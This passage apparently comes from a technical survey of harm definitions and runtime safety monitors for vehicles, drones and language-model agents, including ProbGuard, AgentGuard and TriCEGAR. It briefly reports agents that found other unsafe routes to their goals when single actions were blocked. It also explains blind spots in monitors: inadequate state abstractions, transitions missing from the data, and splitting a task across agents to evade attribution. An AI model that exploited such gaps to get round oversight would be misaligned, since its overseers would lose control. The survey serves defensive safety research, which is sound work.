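Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reject the comparison with a default action. They compare the person's situation with a default utility d, roughly the level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

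- the utility of the actual outcome is below d;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test whether an action "caused" an outcome in the technical sense used here, we replace the action with the alternative, and we may also hold other variables at their actual values. This handles cases where one cause acts before another can. In the earlier example of the failing disk, simply comparing deletion with leaving the file alone shows no harm, because the disk failure would have destroyed the file anyway. But since the agent deleted the file first, the disk failure did not destroy it. If we hold that fact fixed and undo the deletion, the file survives, so the deletion caused the loss.

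The two accounts differ on the case of a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead. On its current path, the car would hit the vehicle in 8 seconds, but its design gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

If the default is to do nothing, steering did no harm under Richens and colleagues' basic definition, since it raised Bob's utility from 0 to 0.5. Beckers and colleagues set d at 1 and hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle. Given that fact, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered, so steering harmed him. They also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not really have led to something worse. Steering was not strict harm, because Bob would really have been worse off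 without it, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

Bob replies that he would have avoided both the vehicle and the fence if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert as a third option, Beckers and colleagues find strict harm. Richens and colleagues' definition gives a harm of 0.5 if the alert is the default. The verdict here depends on the modeller's choice of options as much as on the definition of harm.

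Richens and colleagues answer with a case in which changing the inputs doesn't remove the disagreement. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second sniper shoots him because the officer didn't. The soldier dies whatever the officer does. But if one holds fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so on the rival account the officer harmed him. Avoiding that conclusion would require a d so low that the second sniper did no harm either.

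*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also gives different figures for the two drugs. Drug A harms 16% of patients and drug B 20%, compared with 0 and 10% for Richens and colleagues. The 16% are patients who die with drug A but would have survived with drug B, since four in five of the 20% who die have no allergy. For drug B, every death from the allergic reaction counts as harm, even if the disease would otherwise have killed the patient. Both accounts rank drug A as less harmful. But Richens and colleagues object that doctors call a drug harmful only if it is worse than no treatment, and call it less beneficial if it works less well than another drug.

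Comparing an action with a default is the more practical of the two approaches for a guardrail. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is computationally intractable in general, though they expect real cases to need only a few variables. But even the dose model has continuous doses and outcomes, so checking every possibility is impossible. The plain comparison with a default is too lenient for deciding who was responsible after the event, as the deleted file example shows. Richens and colleagues can classify the deletion as harmful by counting only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the result.

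### Which default

Both accounts require someone to supply a default, and neither has a general rule for choosing it. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a waiter who gets no tip. The customer has harmed him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but has merely failed to benefit him in much of Europe, even though the causal model is the same in both places.

Their main objection to default actions is that performing the default can never count as harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the prescribed drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and implies no approval, so anyone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no treatment. They in turn object to default utilities because, if a thief takes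 money from Bob and a friend then replaces it, Bob is back at his default level and the theft counts as harmless.

The reply about the doctor works for an analyst who can ask several questions about one case, but an agent in operation needs a single default, chosen in advance. "Do nothing" is a poor default, though a tempting one, because if an agent whose job is to back up files every night failed to do so, the failure would not count as harm. It would count if the default were that the agent carries out its assigned duties, but somebody would have to write those duties down.

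A fixed default protects the definition against two later objections. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue that, on the counterfactual account, an act that harms someone can leave them much better off than an alternative that benefits them. For example, an act that leaves someone with a well-being of 10 is harmful if they would otherwise have had 12, and one that leaves them with 2 is beneficial if they would otherwise have had 1. *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022) defends the account by appealing to harms that several acts do together. The puzzle cannot arise if every act in a given case has to be compared with the same default.

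*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises the other objection, using three tuberculosis treatments to show that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a circular ranking. In an invented example, three equal groups of patients respond differently to treatments A, B and C.

| Group | Best result | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |

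Choosing A over B harms two groups and choosing B over A harms one, so B is less harmful than A. By the same count, C is less harmful than B and A is less harmful than C, so the ranking is circular. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a cycle. But if utility depends only on survival, the two drugs again rank equally. Measuring each treatment against one common default also gives a consistent order, though a different default may give a different order.

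### Uses in AI systems

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares actions in pairs and measures the proportion of individuals who do worse under the action that is better on average. Sawant and Stensrud found that pairwise comparisons of this kind can form circles.

The default is easiest to choose when an AI system assists someone who could do the work alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with systems that help a human expert classify something, such as an image, by proposing a set of possible labels. The default is the expert working unaided, so the system does harm when the expert using it gets a wrong answer but would have been right alone. The user sets a limit on the average harm, and the method searches for settings that keep harm below that limit. These settings form a permitted region.

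*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm that an AI agent expects from a decision according to its internal model, using both the counterfactual and the causal account of harm. It also examines how far an observer can bound this expected harm from the agent's behaviour.

The problem of the failing disk also arises in systems with several agents. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording such systems and attributing harm afterwards, replays a recorded run with one agent suppressed and estimates the probability that this averts the harm. Suppose two agents each send the same confidential file. Suppressing only one doesn't stop the leak, so each agent's measured effect is close to zero, and an attacker could exploit this by giving the same task to several agents. *HANSARD* therefore also replays the run with the whole group suppressed. In this example, suppressing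 both agents stops the leak, which identifies the group as the cause but does not divide the responsibility between them.

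## Bayesian networks that assess risk in vehicles and robots

A moving car has a fraction of a second to decide whether it may keep its speed. Engineers usually make that decision in advance by assuming the worst about the surroundings, so the car drives cautiously even when the road is clear. Reich and Trapp (2020) argue in *SINADRA* that these assumptions keep autonomous vehicles from reaching their full performance. They propose a monitor that uses a Bayesian network to estimate the risk of the current situation as the car drives. The range of permitted behavior can then grow in good conditions and shrink in bad ones.

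### From a fault tree to a network

The network starts from a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, its causes and its consequences. They often draw the causes as a fault tree, with the hazard at the top and AND and OR gates connecting it to its causes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows how to turn such a tree into a Bayesian network. Its example is automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out and the car finds a space by itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving.

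Each event in the tree becomes a node, each link from cause to effect becomes an arrow, and the gates become probability tables. For an AND gate, the probability of the effect is the product of the probabilities of its causes. For an OR gate, it is the probability that at least one cause occurs. The engineers also connect events to conditions that the car can measure. Rain, fog, light and speed affect whether the car detects an obstacle, and a wet surface affects whether it brakes in time. When the sensors detect rain, the program sets the weather node to "rain" and recalculates the other probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then outputs a confidence score for the car's object detector, with a variance.

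Multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the causes are independent. Suppose the car misses a pedestrian only when its camera and its laser scanner both fail. Each fails with probability 0.01 in clear weather and 0.3 in fog, and it is foggy 10% of the time. Averaged over the weather, each sensor fails with probability 0.039, and the product is about 0.0015. But fog affects both sensors at once. If they fail independently in any given weather, the true probability is

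0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.0091

or six times as high. A Bayesian network gets this right if it has a fog node with arrows to both sensors, but the engineers have to think of drawing them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which uses Bayesian networks to assess risk at the design stage, warns of the same inaccuracy when several nodes depend on a common variable.

### Predicting what the car in front will do

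A simple measure of collision risk is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed. It doesn't account for the chance that the car in front is about to brake. SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment) includes the reasons a driver might brake, so its risk estimate can rise before the driver brakes. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source program that makes this estimate in four steps.

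1. It identifies the type of situation, such as following another car.
2. A Bayesian network estimates what the other driver intends to do.
3. The program generates a distribution of paths that the other car might take.
4. It calculates the risk from these paths.

Reich and colleagues demonstrated the program on a braking car in CARLA, a driving simulator. An example with invented figures shows what the network adds. Suppose the driver in front brakes hard with probability 0.02 on an open road and 0.3 when someone is waiting at a crossing, and that hard braking at the present distance would cause a collision with probability 0.1. Seeing a pedestrian waiting raises the risk of collision from 0.002 to 0.03, although neither car has changed its speed. If the limit is 0.01, the following car has to drop back until hard braking would cause a collision with probability at most 0.033.

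*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the risk estimate to adjust existing driving rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, prescribes safe distances between cars, using parameters that engineers fix in advance. Human drivers often break these rules, so a car that always follows them may drive too cautiously, which is not necessarily safer. A risk monitor could reduce the distances when the risk is low and increase them when it is high.

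*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) feeds the network's prediction into the program that plans the car's path. The planner keeps the car within its constraints with a chosen probability, and an emergency braking assistant takes over if the car violates one.

The backup is necessary because nobody yet knows how to verify such a monitor to the standard of conventional safety software. Schneider and colleagues call this an open research question, particularly for monitors that use AI-based models. They would rely on a simple, conventionally engineered braking layer as the last defence against a collision, and use the risk monitor to make sure the car rarely needs it. This is sensible, but it means that the network mainly improves performance at an acceptable risk and does not replace the brake.

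### Bow-tie diagrams and hazard rates

ReSonAte, which Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University introduced in 2021, instead starts from a bow-tie diagram. The diagram has a hazardous event at its centre, with lines running to it from the threats on the left that could cause it and on to the possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the lines represent safeguards. Those on the left keep a threat from causing the event, and those on the right limit the damage afterwards.

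ReSonAte adds probabilities that depend on the current state s of the vehicle and its surroundings. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a later paper by the same group, explains that the method needs the frequency of each threat in each state, f_e(s), and the probability that each barrier works, f_b(s). The state can include the weather, failures of sensors or actuators, and the output of an anomaly detector. With one threat and one barrier, the hazard rate is

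λ(s) = f_e(s) × (1 − f_b(s))

and the probability of the hazard within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), if the rate stays constant.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car 0.02 times a minute, or once every 50 minutes, and the safeguard is automatic braking.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Threats per minute | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability that the safeguard fails | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Hazard rate per minute | 0.001 | 0.008 |
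| Probability of the hazard within 30 minutes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With a limit of 0.005 a minute, the car may drive in clear weather but not in fog. It might be able to slow down instead of stopping, because a slower speed would be permitted if it reduced the safeguard's probability of failure in fog to 0.25 or less.

Limiting a rate avoids a weakness of guardrails that check each action separately, because dividing a drive into more actions doesn't change the total risk the limit allows. The total risk still grows with time, so whoever sets the limit has to consider how long the trips are. A car whose hazard rate stayed exactly at the limit for half an hour would encounter the hazard with probability 0.14. The calculation uses only the present state, so a monitor that predicts later states can warn earlier, as in the experiment with the Apollo driving software in the next section.

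According to Vanderbilt University, ReSonAte's developers have demonstrated it on a simulated car in CARLA and a simulated underwater vehicle, so the same method works for two very different machines. But simulations cannot establish that the calculated rates match those on real roads or at sea, where the threats and safeguards may behave differently.

### Where the probabilities come from

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance have experts fill in most of the initial tables and then refine them with data from simulations or operation. ReSonAte's developers estimate its tables from calibration data. For SINADRA, Schneider and colleagues cite a method for learning networks from data, including a network that predicts lane changes from recordings of motorway traffic.

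The hazard rate is a product, so an error in a table changes it proportionally. If an expert believes that braking fails in fog with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, the estimated rate is 0.004 and the car drives into the fog. An error in the frequency of threats may matter less. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the expert thinks, the true rates are 0.002 and 0.016, but both decisions stay the same. Small errors about a reliable safeguard are easy to overlook. If an expert says that braking works 98% of the time in clear weather and the true figure is 95%, the estimated hazard rate is only 40% of the true rate.

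Estimates from test data also have a margin of error. If the safeguard fails in 8 of 20 simulated tests in fog, its estimated failure probability is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.11. The hazard rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.0036 to 0.012, so 20 tests are too few to decide whether the car may drive. More tests would settle this, but each condition added to the state multiplies the number of cases to test. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 cases, and the dangerous ones may be rare.

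Learned values can also be plainly wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees, which learned if-then rules from simulated drives, to refine the conditions in which the parking car may operate. Under two of the published rules, a car going faster than 57 km/h in very heavy rain is within its permitted conditions if the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside them if it is higher. If fog means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the rules allow this speed only when the car sees less far. This probably results from which situations the simulation happened to contain. An engineer can spot the mistake by reading the rules, which is an advantage over a neural network that contains the same mistake in its weights.

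A table entry in the same paper could mislead in another way. To measure whether the detector's training data is complete, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the data by the total number of samples. If fog is relevant, a thousand pictures of one foggy car park would get a perfect score, even though the data might include no snow. The network's confidence in the detector would then be too high, even if all its other tables were correct.

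None of these corrections helps if the diagram omits a threat. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* acknowledges that no known method of identifying hazards is guaranteed to find them all. A later section discusses this problem.

### When the car misjudges the weather

Even if the tables are perfect, the monitor must infer which row applies. Suppose it is foggy 10% of the time, and a detector reports fog with probability 0.9 when there is fog and 0.05 when there isn't. After a report of fog, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.09 / 0.135 = 0.67 that the report is correct. The estimated hazard rate, averaged over fog and no fog, is then 0.0057, which is above the limit, so the car stops or slows down. Without a report, the probability of fog falls to 0.012 and the estimated rate to 0.0011. But the detector misses fog 10% of the time, and the car then keeps driving when the true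 rate is 0.008, about seven times the estimate.

The monitor also allows driving when the presence of fog is highly uncertain. At a 50% probability of fog, the average rate is 0.0045, just within the limit, but the rate is 0.008 if there is fog. Averaging obscures the dangerous case, as it did for the storage volume with four theories about its backups. A more cautious monitor would use the rate for fog unless fog was very unlikely.

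Schneider and colleagues favour this kind of caution and would have the monitor assume a higher risk when perception is uncertain. They note, however, that a single reading is often so uncertain that the car would react too often. One remedy they cite is to combine readings from several moments. This works well if the errors are temporary, but a dirty lens distorts every image in the same way, so combining them would only raise the confidence assigned to a wrong reading.

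### Search-and-rescue drones

The most informative recent test of SINADRA involves drones instead of cars. In *Multi-Partner Project*, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) combined it with several other monitors on a platform for three drones that search a disaster area for people. They tested the platform in simulation and in the field. When the image recognition is uncertain, SINADRA estimates how serious it would be to have missed someone. The drones scan the area again immediately if the risk is high and move on if it is low.

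In the reported search, the uncertainty exceeded a 90% threshold while a drone was flying high, so the drone descended. The uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and the search's accuracy rose to 99.8%. Nikolaou and colleagues credit the monitors with this accuracy but don't report the accuracy at the higher altitude. Two other tools, SafeML and DeepKnowledge, also contributed to the uncertainty estimate, so the result doesn't show how much SINADRA helped.

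The detector's "uncertainty" is also poorly calibrated. It is 75% even though the detector is right 99.8% of the time, so it is not a probability of error. It may still help decide when to fly lower, but an engineer who entered it in a Bayesian network as the probability of missing a person would greatly overestimate the risk.

A second result concerns availability, the share of time in which a drone can do its job. One drone's battery overheated and dropped from 80% to 40% charge after 250 seconds. With the monitors, the drone finished its mission at about 510 seconds instead of returning to base for a new battery, and availability was about 91% instead of 80%. SafeDrones, a separate monitor that combines fault trees with Markov models, made this possible by letting the drone continue until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, which happened around when the mission ended. With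 a threshold of 0.1, the drone would have had to land earlier. The gain in availability therefore came partly from accepting a risk of failure that few operators would tolerate when flying over a crowd.

Computing time is unlikely to keep such monitors out of ordinary vehicles. Tian and Shi (2025), in *Context-aware Risk Assessment and Its Application in Autonomous Driving*, report that their own risk index takes only 3.6 milliseconds per decision and substantially improves safety. It is unclear whether any manufacturer uses SINADRA, ReSonAte or a similar monitor commercially. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, industrial evaluations of the drone project's tools brought significant improvements for robotics engineers. This is evidence of interest from industry, but it doesn't show that any product on sale includes such a monitor.

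## Predicting violations by household and driving agents with a Markov chain

A household robot may be allowed to turn on a stove and to leave the kitchen, but it can cause a fire if it does both and stays away too long. A guardrail that checks each action separately detects no violation until the time is up. ProbGuard, a monitor from 2026, is designed to warn earlier. It learns from recorded runs how an agent tends to move from one situation to the next, then calculates the probability that the current run will stay safe. It fills in its table by counting these moves, whereas experts fill in many of the tables in the Bayesian networks for vehicles.

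The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. A higher θ is therefore stricter, and the harm threshold C is 1 − θ. (In the shield of Brorholt and colleagues, θ was the permitted risk, so it worked the other way round.)

### From recorded runs to a table

ProbGuard tracks only the conditions in the rule it monitors. Under the stove rule, the agent must never be out of the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. It has three yes-or-no conditions, or predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent has been away too long. ProbGuard describes each moment of a run by these three answers, so it does not record why the agent left. Three predicates allow at most eight abstract states, and some of those cannot occur, such as one in which the agent is in the kitchen and has also been away too long.

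A developer has to write the code that extracts these answers from raw observations and specify which transitions between states are possible. For household agents, this took about 200 lines. Someone also has to express the rule formally, and using a language model for this is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

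ProbGuard then counts how often each transition between states occurs in the recorded runs. In this invented example, there are six short runs, one of which begins with the agent already out of the kitchen. For simplicity, turning off the stove ends a run safely, and an absent agent either returns by the next step or exceeds the time limit.

| Present state | Next state | Count | Share | Smoothed probability |
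|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove on, agent present | Stove off | 5 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| Stove on, agent present | Unchanged | 1 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Stove on, agent present | Agent absent | 1 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Stove on, agent absent | Agent returns | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stove on, agent absent | Time limit exceeded (unsafe) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column uses Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every possible transition:

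P(next state | present state) = (count of this transition + 1) / (count of all transitions from the present state + k)

where k is the number of possible next states. From the first state, the probability of turning off the stove is (5 + 1) / (7 + 3) = 0.6. Smoothing matters most for events that the recordings happen to miss. If both absences had ended with the agent's return, the plain share would put the probability of exceeding the limit at zero, and the monitor would never warn. Smoothing would put it at 1/4.

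### The probability of staying safe

The table defines a Markov chain. By assumption, the next state depends only on the present one (the Markov property), so an agent that has already wandered off twice gets the same prediction as one in the same state that has never left.

This assumption makes the risk easy to calculate. Let p be the probability of staying safe when the agent is present, and q the same probability when it is absent. Each equals the average of the probabilities in the possible next states, weighted by how likely those are:

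p = 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × p + 0.2 × q

q = 0.5 × p + 0.5 × 0

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.7p = 0.6, so p is 0.857 and q is 0.429. A program called a probabilistic model checker automates such calculations. Given a model and a formal property, it computes the probability that a run of the model satisfies the property. ProbGuard uses a standard model checker called PRISM.

| θ | Agent present (0.857) | Agent absent (0.429) |
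|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Intervene | Intervene |
| 0.7 | Continue | Intervene |
| 0.3 | Continue | Continue |

With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes whenever the stove is on, even if the agent is standing next to it. With θ = 0.7, it intervenes only after the agent has left, and with θ = 0.3, only after the time limit has passed. Smoothing changes only the decision at θ = 0.9. With unsmoothed shares, p would be 10/11, or 0.909, and the monitor would let the agent cook.

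Running the model checker takes about 430 milliseconds per decision. But the chain stays fixed after training, so ProbGuard can calculate the probability for each state in advance and look it up when needed. The lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

### Rules with deadlines

Many traffic rules require a response within a set time. For example, a car must move off within ten seconds once the light is green and nobody with priority is in the way. The state "green light, car stationary" is the same after one second as after nine, so a chain built only from these predicates would not show that the deadline was near.

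ProbGuard therefore adds a countdown to the state. The countdown starts when the light turns green and the way is clear, drops by one every control cycle (a tenth of a second), and resets if the car moves off. If it reaches zero, the run enters a violation state it can never leave. Missing a deadline then means reaching a particular state, so the model checker can handle it the same way as the unattended stove.

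Suppose a car has three cycles left and responds with probability 0.5 in each. Its probability of meeting the deadline is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. This drops to 0.75 after one cycle without a response and to 0.5 after two, so a monitor with θ = 0.7 intervenes only in the last cycle. The countdown follows fixed rules and needs no extra data. But the chain assumes that a waiting car is equally likely to respond in every cycle, whereas a real car that has not moved for nine seconds at a green light is probably stuck.

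### Warning times in a driving simulator

ProbGuard's developers tested it in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control code and doesn't use a language model. They took seven scenarios that lead to a collision or a traffic violation and learned a chain from 30 runs of each. They then measured how many seconds before the violation the monitor gave its first warning. To count false alarms, they also ran the monitor on safe runs from six scenarios, such as lane changes and pedestrian crossings.

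| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Not stopping at a red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Not stopping at a red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Not stopping at a red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, left turn | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, another scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
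| Not yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also flagged every safe run. A monitor can maximize warning time by sounding an alarm at the start of every drive, but such alarms don't distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms, and its earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation. It warned before every violation, as its developers report, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. One of these warnings came only 0.01 seconds ahead, although the monitor needs roughly 0.1 seconds for its calculation. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a monitor that wrongly flagged one scenario in five would still raise no false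 alarms in six scenarios about a quarter of the time.

With θ = 0.3, the monitor allows a predicted violation probability of up to 0.7, which few people would accept for a car. The left turn shows why a stricter threshold didn't work. In the chain, a slow-moving car had a 47% risk of collision when nobody with priority was ahead and 57% when another vehicle had priority, so its probability of staying safe was 0.53 or 0.43. A threshold of 0.7 flags both situations, 0.5 flags only the second and 0.3 flags neither, which fits their warning times of 23.87, 1.76 and 0.34 seconds.

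Risks of around 50% are plausible for a scenario designed to cause collisions, but not for ordinary driving. The developers attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned probabilities. The choice of training runs may also have contributed, since a chain learned from runs with frequent violations will overestimate the risk where violations are rare.

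ProbGuard often warned earlier than REDriver, an older monitor that measures how far a car is from a violation in raw quantities such as speed or distance. REDriver gave no advance warning in three of the scenarios at its two less sensitive settings. But the comparison doesn't include REDriver's false alarms, so we can't tell from it which monitor better separates dangerous runs from safe ones.

### Safety and completed tasks in a simulated household

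In the second experiment, the language model GPT-4o mini controlled a household agent in tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of hazardous chores. ProbGuard again learned from 30 runs per task. When it predicted a violation, it either halted the agent or re-prompted it with an alert, which the agent could ignore. The alert included the rule, the current state and the transition that made the run risky.

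For comparison, the last column of the table gives the completion rate that would remain if someone stopped runs at random until unsafe outcomes fell to the same level.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Completed with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
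| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 20.6% |

Halting at θ = 0.9 prevented about 38 unsafe outcomes per 100 runs, but it also prevented 49 task completions. The stove example suggests why, since at that threshold the monitor stops the agent as soon as it starts to cook. Halting did better than chance at every threshold, but at the strictest setting the agent completed only about one task in ten.

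Re-prompting was a much better use of the same predictions. It reduced unsafe outcomes by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks, because an agent that receives an alert in time can turn off the stove and continue the task. Unsafe outcomes were still more than five times as common as with halting. The chain's predictions are also less reliable after an alert, because the developers trained it on runs without alerts. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a more capable one might respond to alerts differently.

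Blocking single actions can be worse than either approach. Dantas and colleagues describe a test on simulated transactions in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes to their goals. They call this loss the "verifier tax". The evidence for it comes from a single experiment, and they rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very uncertain. ProbGuard is less prone to this problem because it judges the state an agent has reached rather than a single action, but it would still miss an unsafe route that involves none of its predicates.

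### Why 30 runs are not enough

ProbGuard has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) statistical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calculated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. The developers set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05.

For a single probability, such as the risk of a violation from the start of a run, a standard formula gives a sufficient number of independent runs:

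n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With the developers' values, the formula requires 185 runs. They estimate that the driving scenarios need between 185 and 1,016, and that the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 because they want the guarantee to cover many properties at once. They used 30 runs in both experiments, and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify it. With 30 runs, the formula gives a margin of about 0.25 instead of 0.1. If the estimate is 0.857, the true probability could then be anywhere from 0.61 to 1, so it could be above or below a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9.

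Even 185 runs would not be enough for every decision. With a margin of 0.1, the true value could be 0.95 when the estimate is 0.857, which would put it above a threshold of 0.9. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many runs. The 185 runs also apply only to estimating the risk at the start of a run, but the monitor has to estimate it from the agent's current state. In the stove example, only two of the nine recorded transitions started with the agent absent, the condition in which an accurate estimate matters most.

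Driving is also difficult because a car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of control cycles. Suppose it leaves that state for a safe one with probability 0.00001 per cycle, and for a collision with the same probability, so its eventual risk of collision is 0.5. If the chain overestimates the per-cycle probability of a collision as 0.00003, the predicted eventual risk rises to 0.75. An error of 0.00002 per cycle therefore becomes an error of 0.25 in the eventual risk, more than 10,000 times as large. The developers measured a corresponding factor of between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for driving, compared with at most 481 for the household agent. The data needed for the broader guarantee grows with the square of this factor, which makes the guarantee impractical for driving.

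The developers therefore dropped smoothing for driving and used the observed transition frequencies, which have a guarantee for a narrower set of properties. But this method gives any unrecorded transition a probability of zero, so if none of the 30 runs contains a particular way of getting into a collision, the monitor cannot predict a collision that happens that way.

### More data and the wrong states

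The guarantee concerns errors from limited data, and it assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain. Suppose half of the robot's absences are short errands from which it always returns, and in the other half it has moved on to another task and forgotten the stove. The reason for each absence is independent of earlier ones. The predicates don't record the reason, so the chain correctly learns that half of all absences end in a return, and it gives the robot a 0.429 probability of staying safe whenever it is absent.

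The true probability is 0.857 on an errand and zero if the robot has forgotten the stove. The monitor would never warn with θ = 0.3, even when a violation was certain, and would interrupt every errand with θ = 0.7. Recording a million runs would only estimate the same 0.429 more precisely. ProbGuard's developers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover an inadequate abstraction. Adding a predicate for the robot's current task would fix this case, but somebody first has to realise that the task matters.

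### Learning the model during operation

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that starts without a model and learns one while the agent works. After each update, the monitor sends the model to Storm, another model checker, and can raise an alert if a result crosses a limit. The main example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that uses 14 tools to fix software bugs. A very high expected number of steps to completion suggests that the agent is repeating steps without making progress, so the monitor could stop it before it exceeds its budget. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and reports no measurements of its effect on safety.

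AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process instead of a chain. This type of model assigns probabilities to the results of each action but not to the agent's choice of action, so the model checker calculates the range of risk over all the ways the agent might choose. Suppose the robot in the kitchen can either turn off the stove, which always works, or leave. If it always turns off the stove, its risk of a violation is 0. If it always leaves, it exceeds the time limit with probability 0.5 each time, so it will eventually cause a violation, and its risk is 1. The range is therefore 0 to 1. ProbGuard's chain gives a single risk of 0.143 because it includes how often the agent actually leaves.

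The designer of a monitor has to choose which end of the range to use. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026), a follow-up to AgentGuard, calculates the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure, and suggests a warning when the lowest probability of failure exceeds a threshold. Both figures assume that the agent makes the best choice at every step. While the robot is in the kitchen, its lowest probability of failure stays at 0, however often it has forgotten the stove before. Using the highest probability of failure would be more cautious, but it would rule out almost any agent with access to a dangerous tool.

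Learning during operation lets the model follow changes in the agent or its tools, but the model may also learn a gradual decline as normal behavior. A later section covers how to detect such changes. The first runs are the least protected because the model has hardly any data. Koohestani and colleagues warn that early estimates may be unstable, and they use plain counts without smoothing, so a failure that has not yet occurred gets an estimated probability of zero.

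Developers must define the states by hand in both AgentGuard and ProbGuard. TriCEGAR instead learns the states from traces with a decision tree, which sorts situations by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has written any files yet. At each branch, TriCEGAR picks the question whose answer best predicts which tool the agent will use next.

Koohestani and colleagues tried this on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They built the model from 1,000 randomly generated normal traces, then tested it on 1,000 traces with deliberate anomalies. The monitor flags a trace if the model assigns it a low probability. It detected traces of unusual length and traces with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms when checking for unusual balance. The researchers suspect that some of the learned states lump together different kinds of behaviour. They plan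 to split such states automatically when the model checker's results conflict with the recorded traces, but have not yet built this part.

Choosing states by how well they predict the next tool could also discard information that matters for safety. If an agent deletes files whether or not they have a backup, knowing about the backup doesn't help predict its next action. The tree would therefore not split on backups, and the model would put a harmless deletion and a ruinous one in the same state.

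## Bounding the chance that a tool-using agent leaks data

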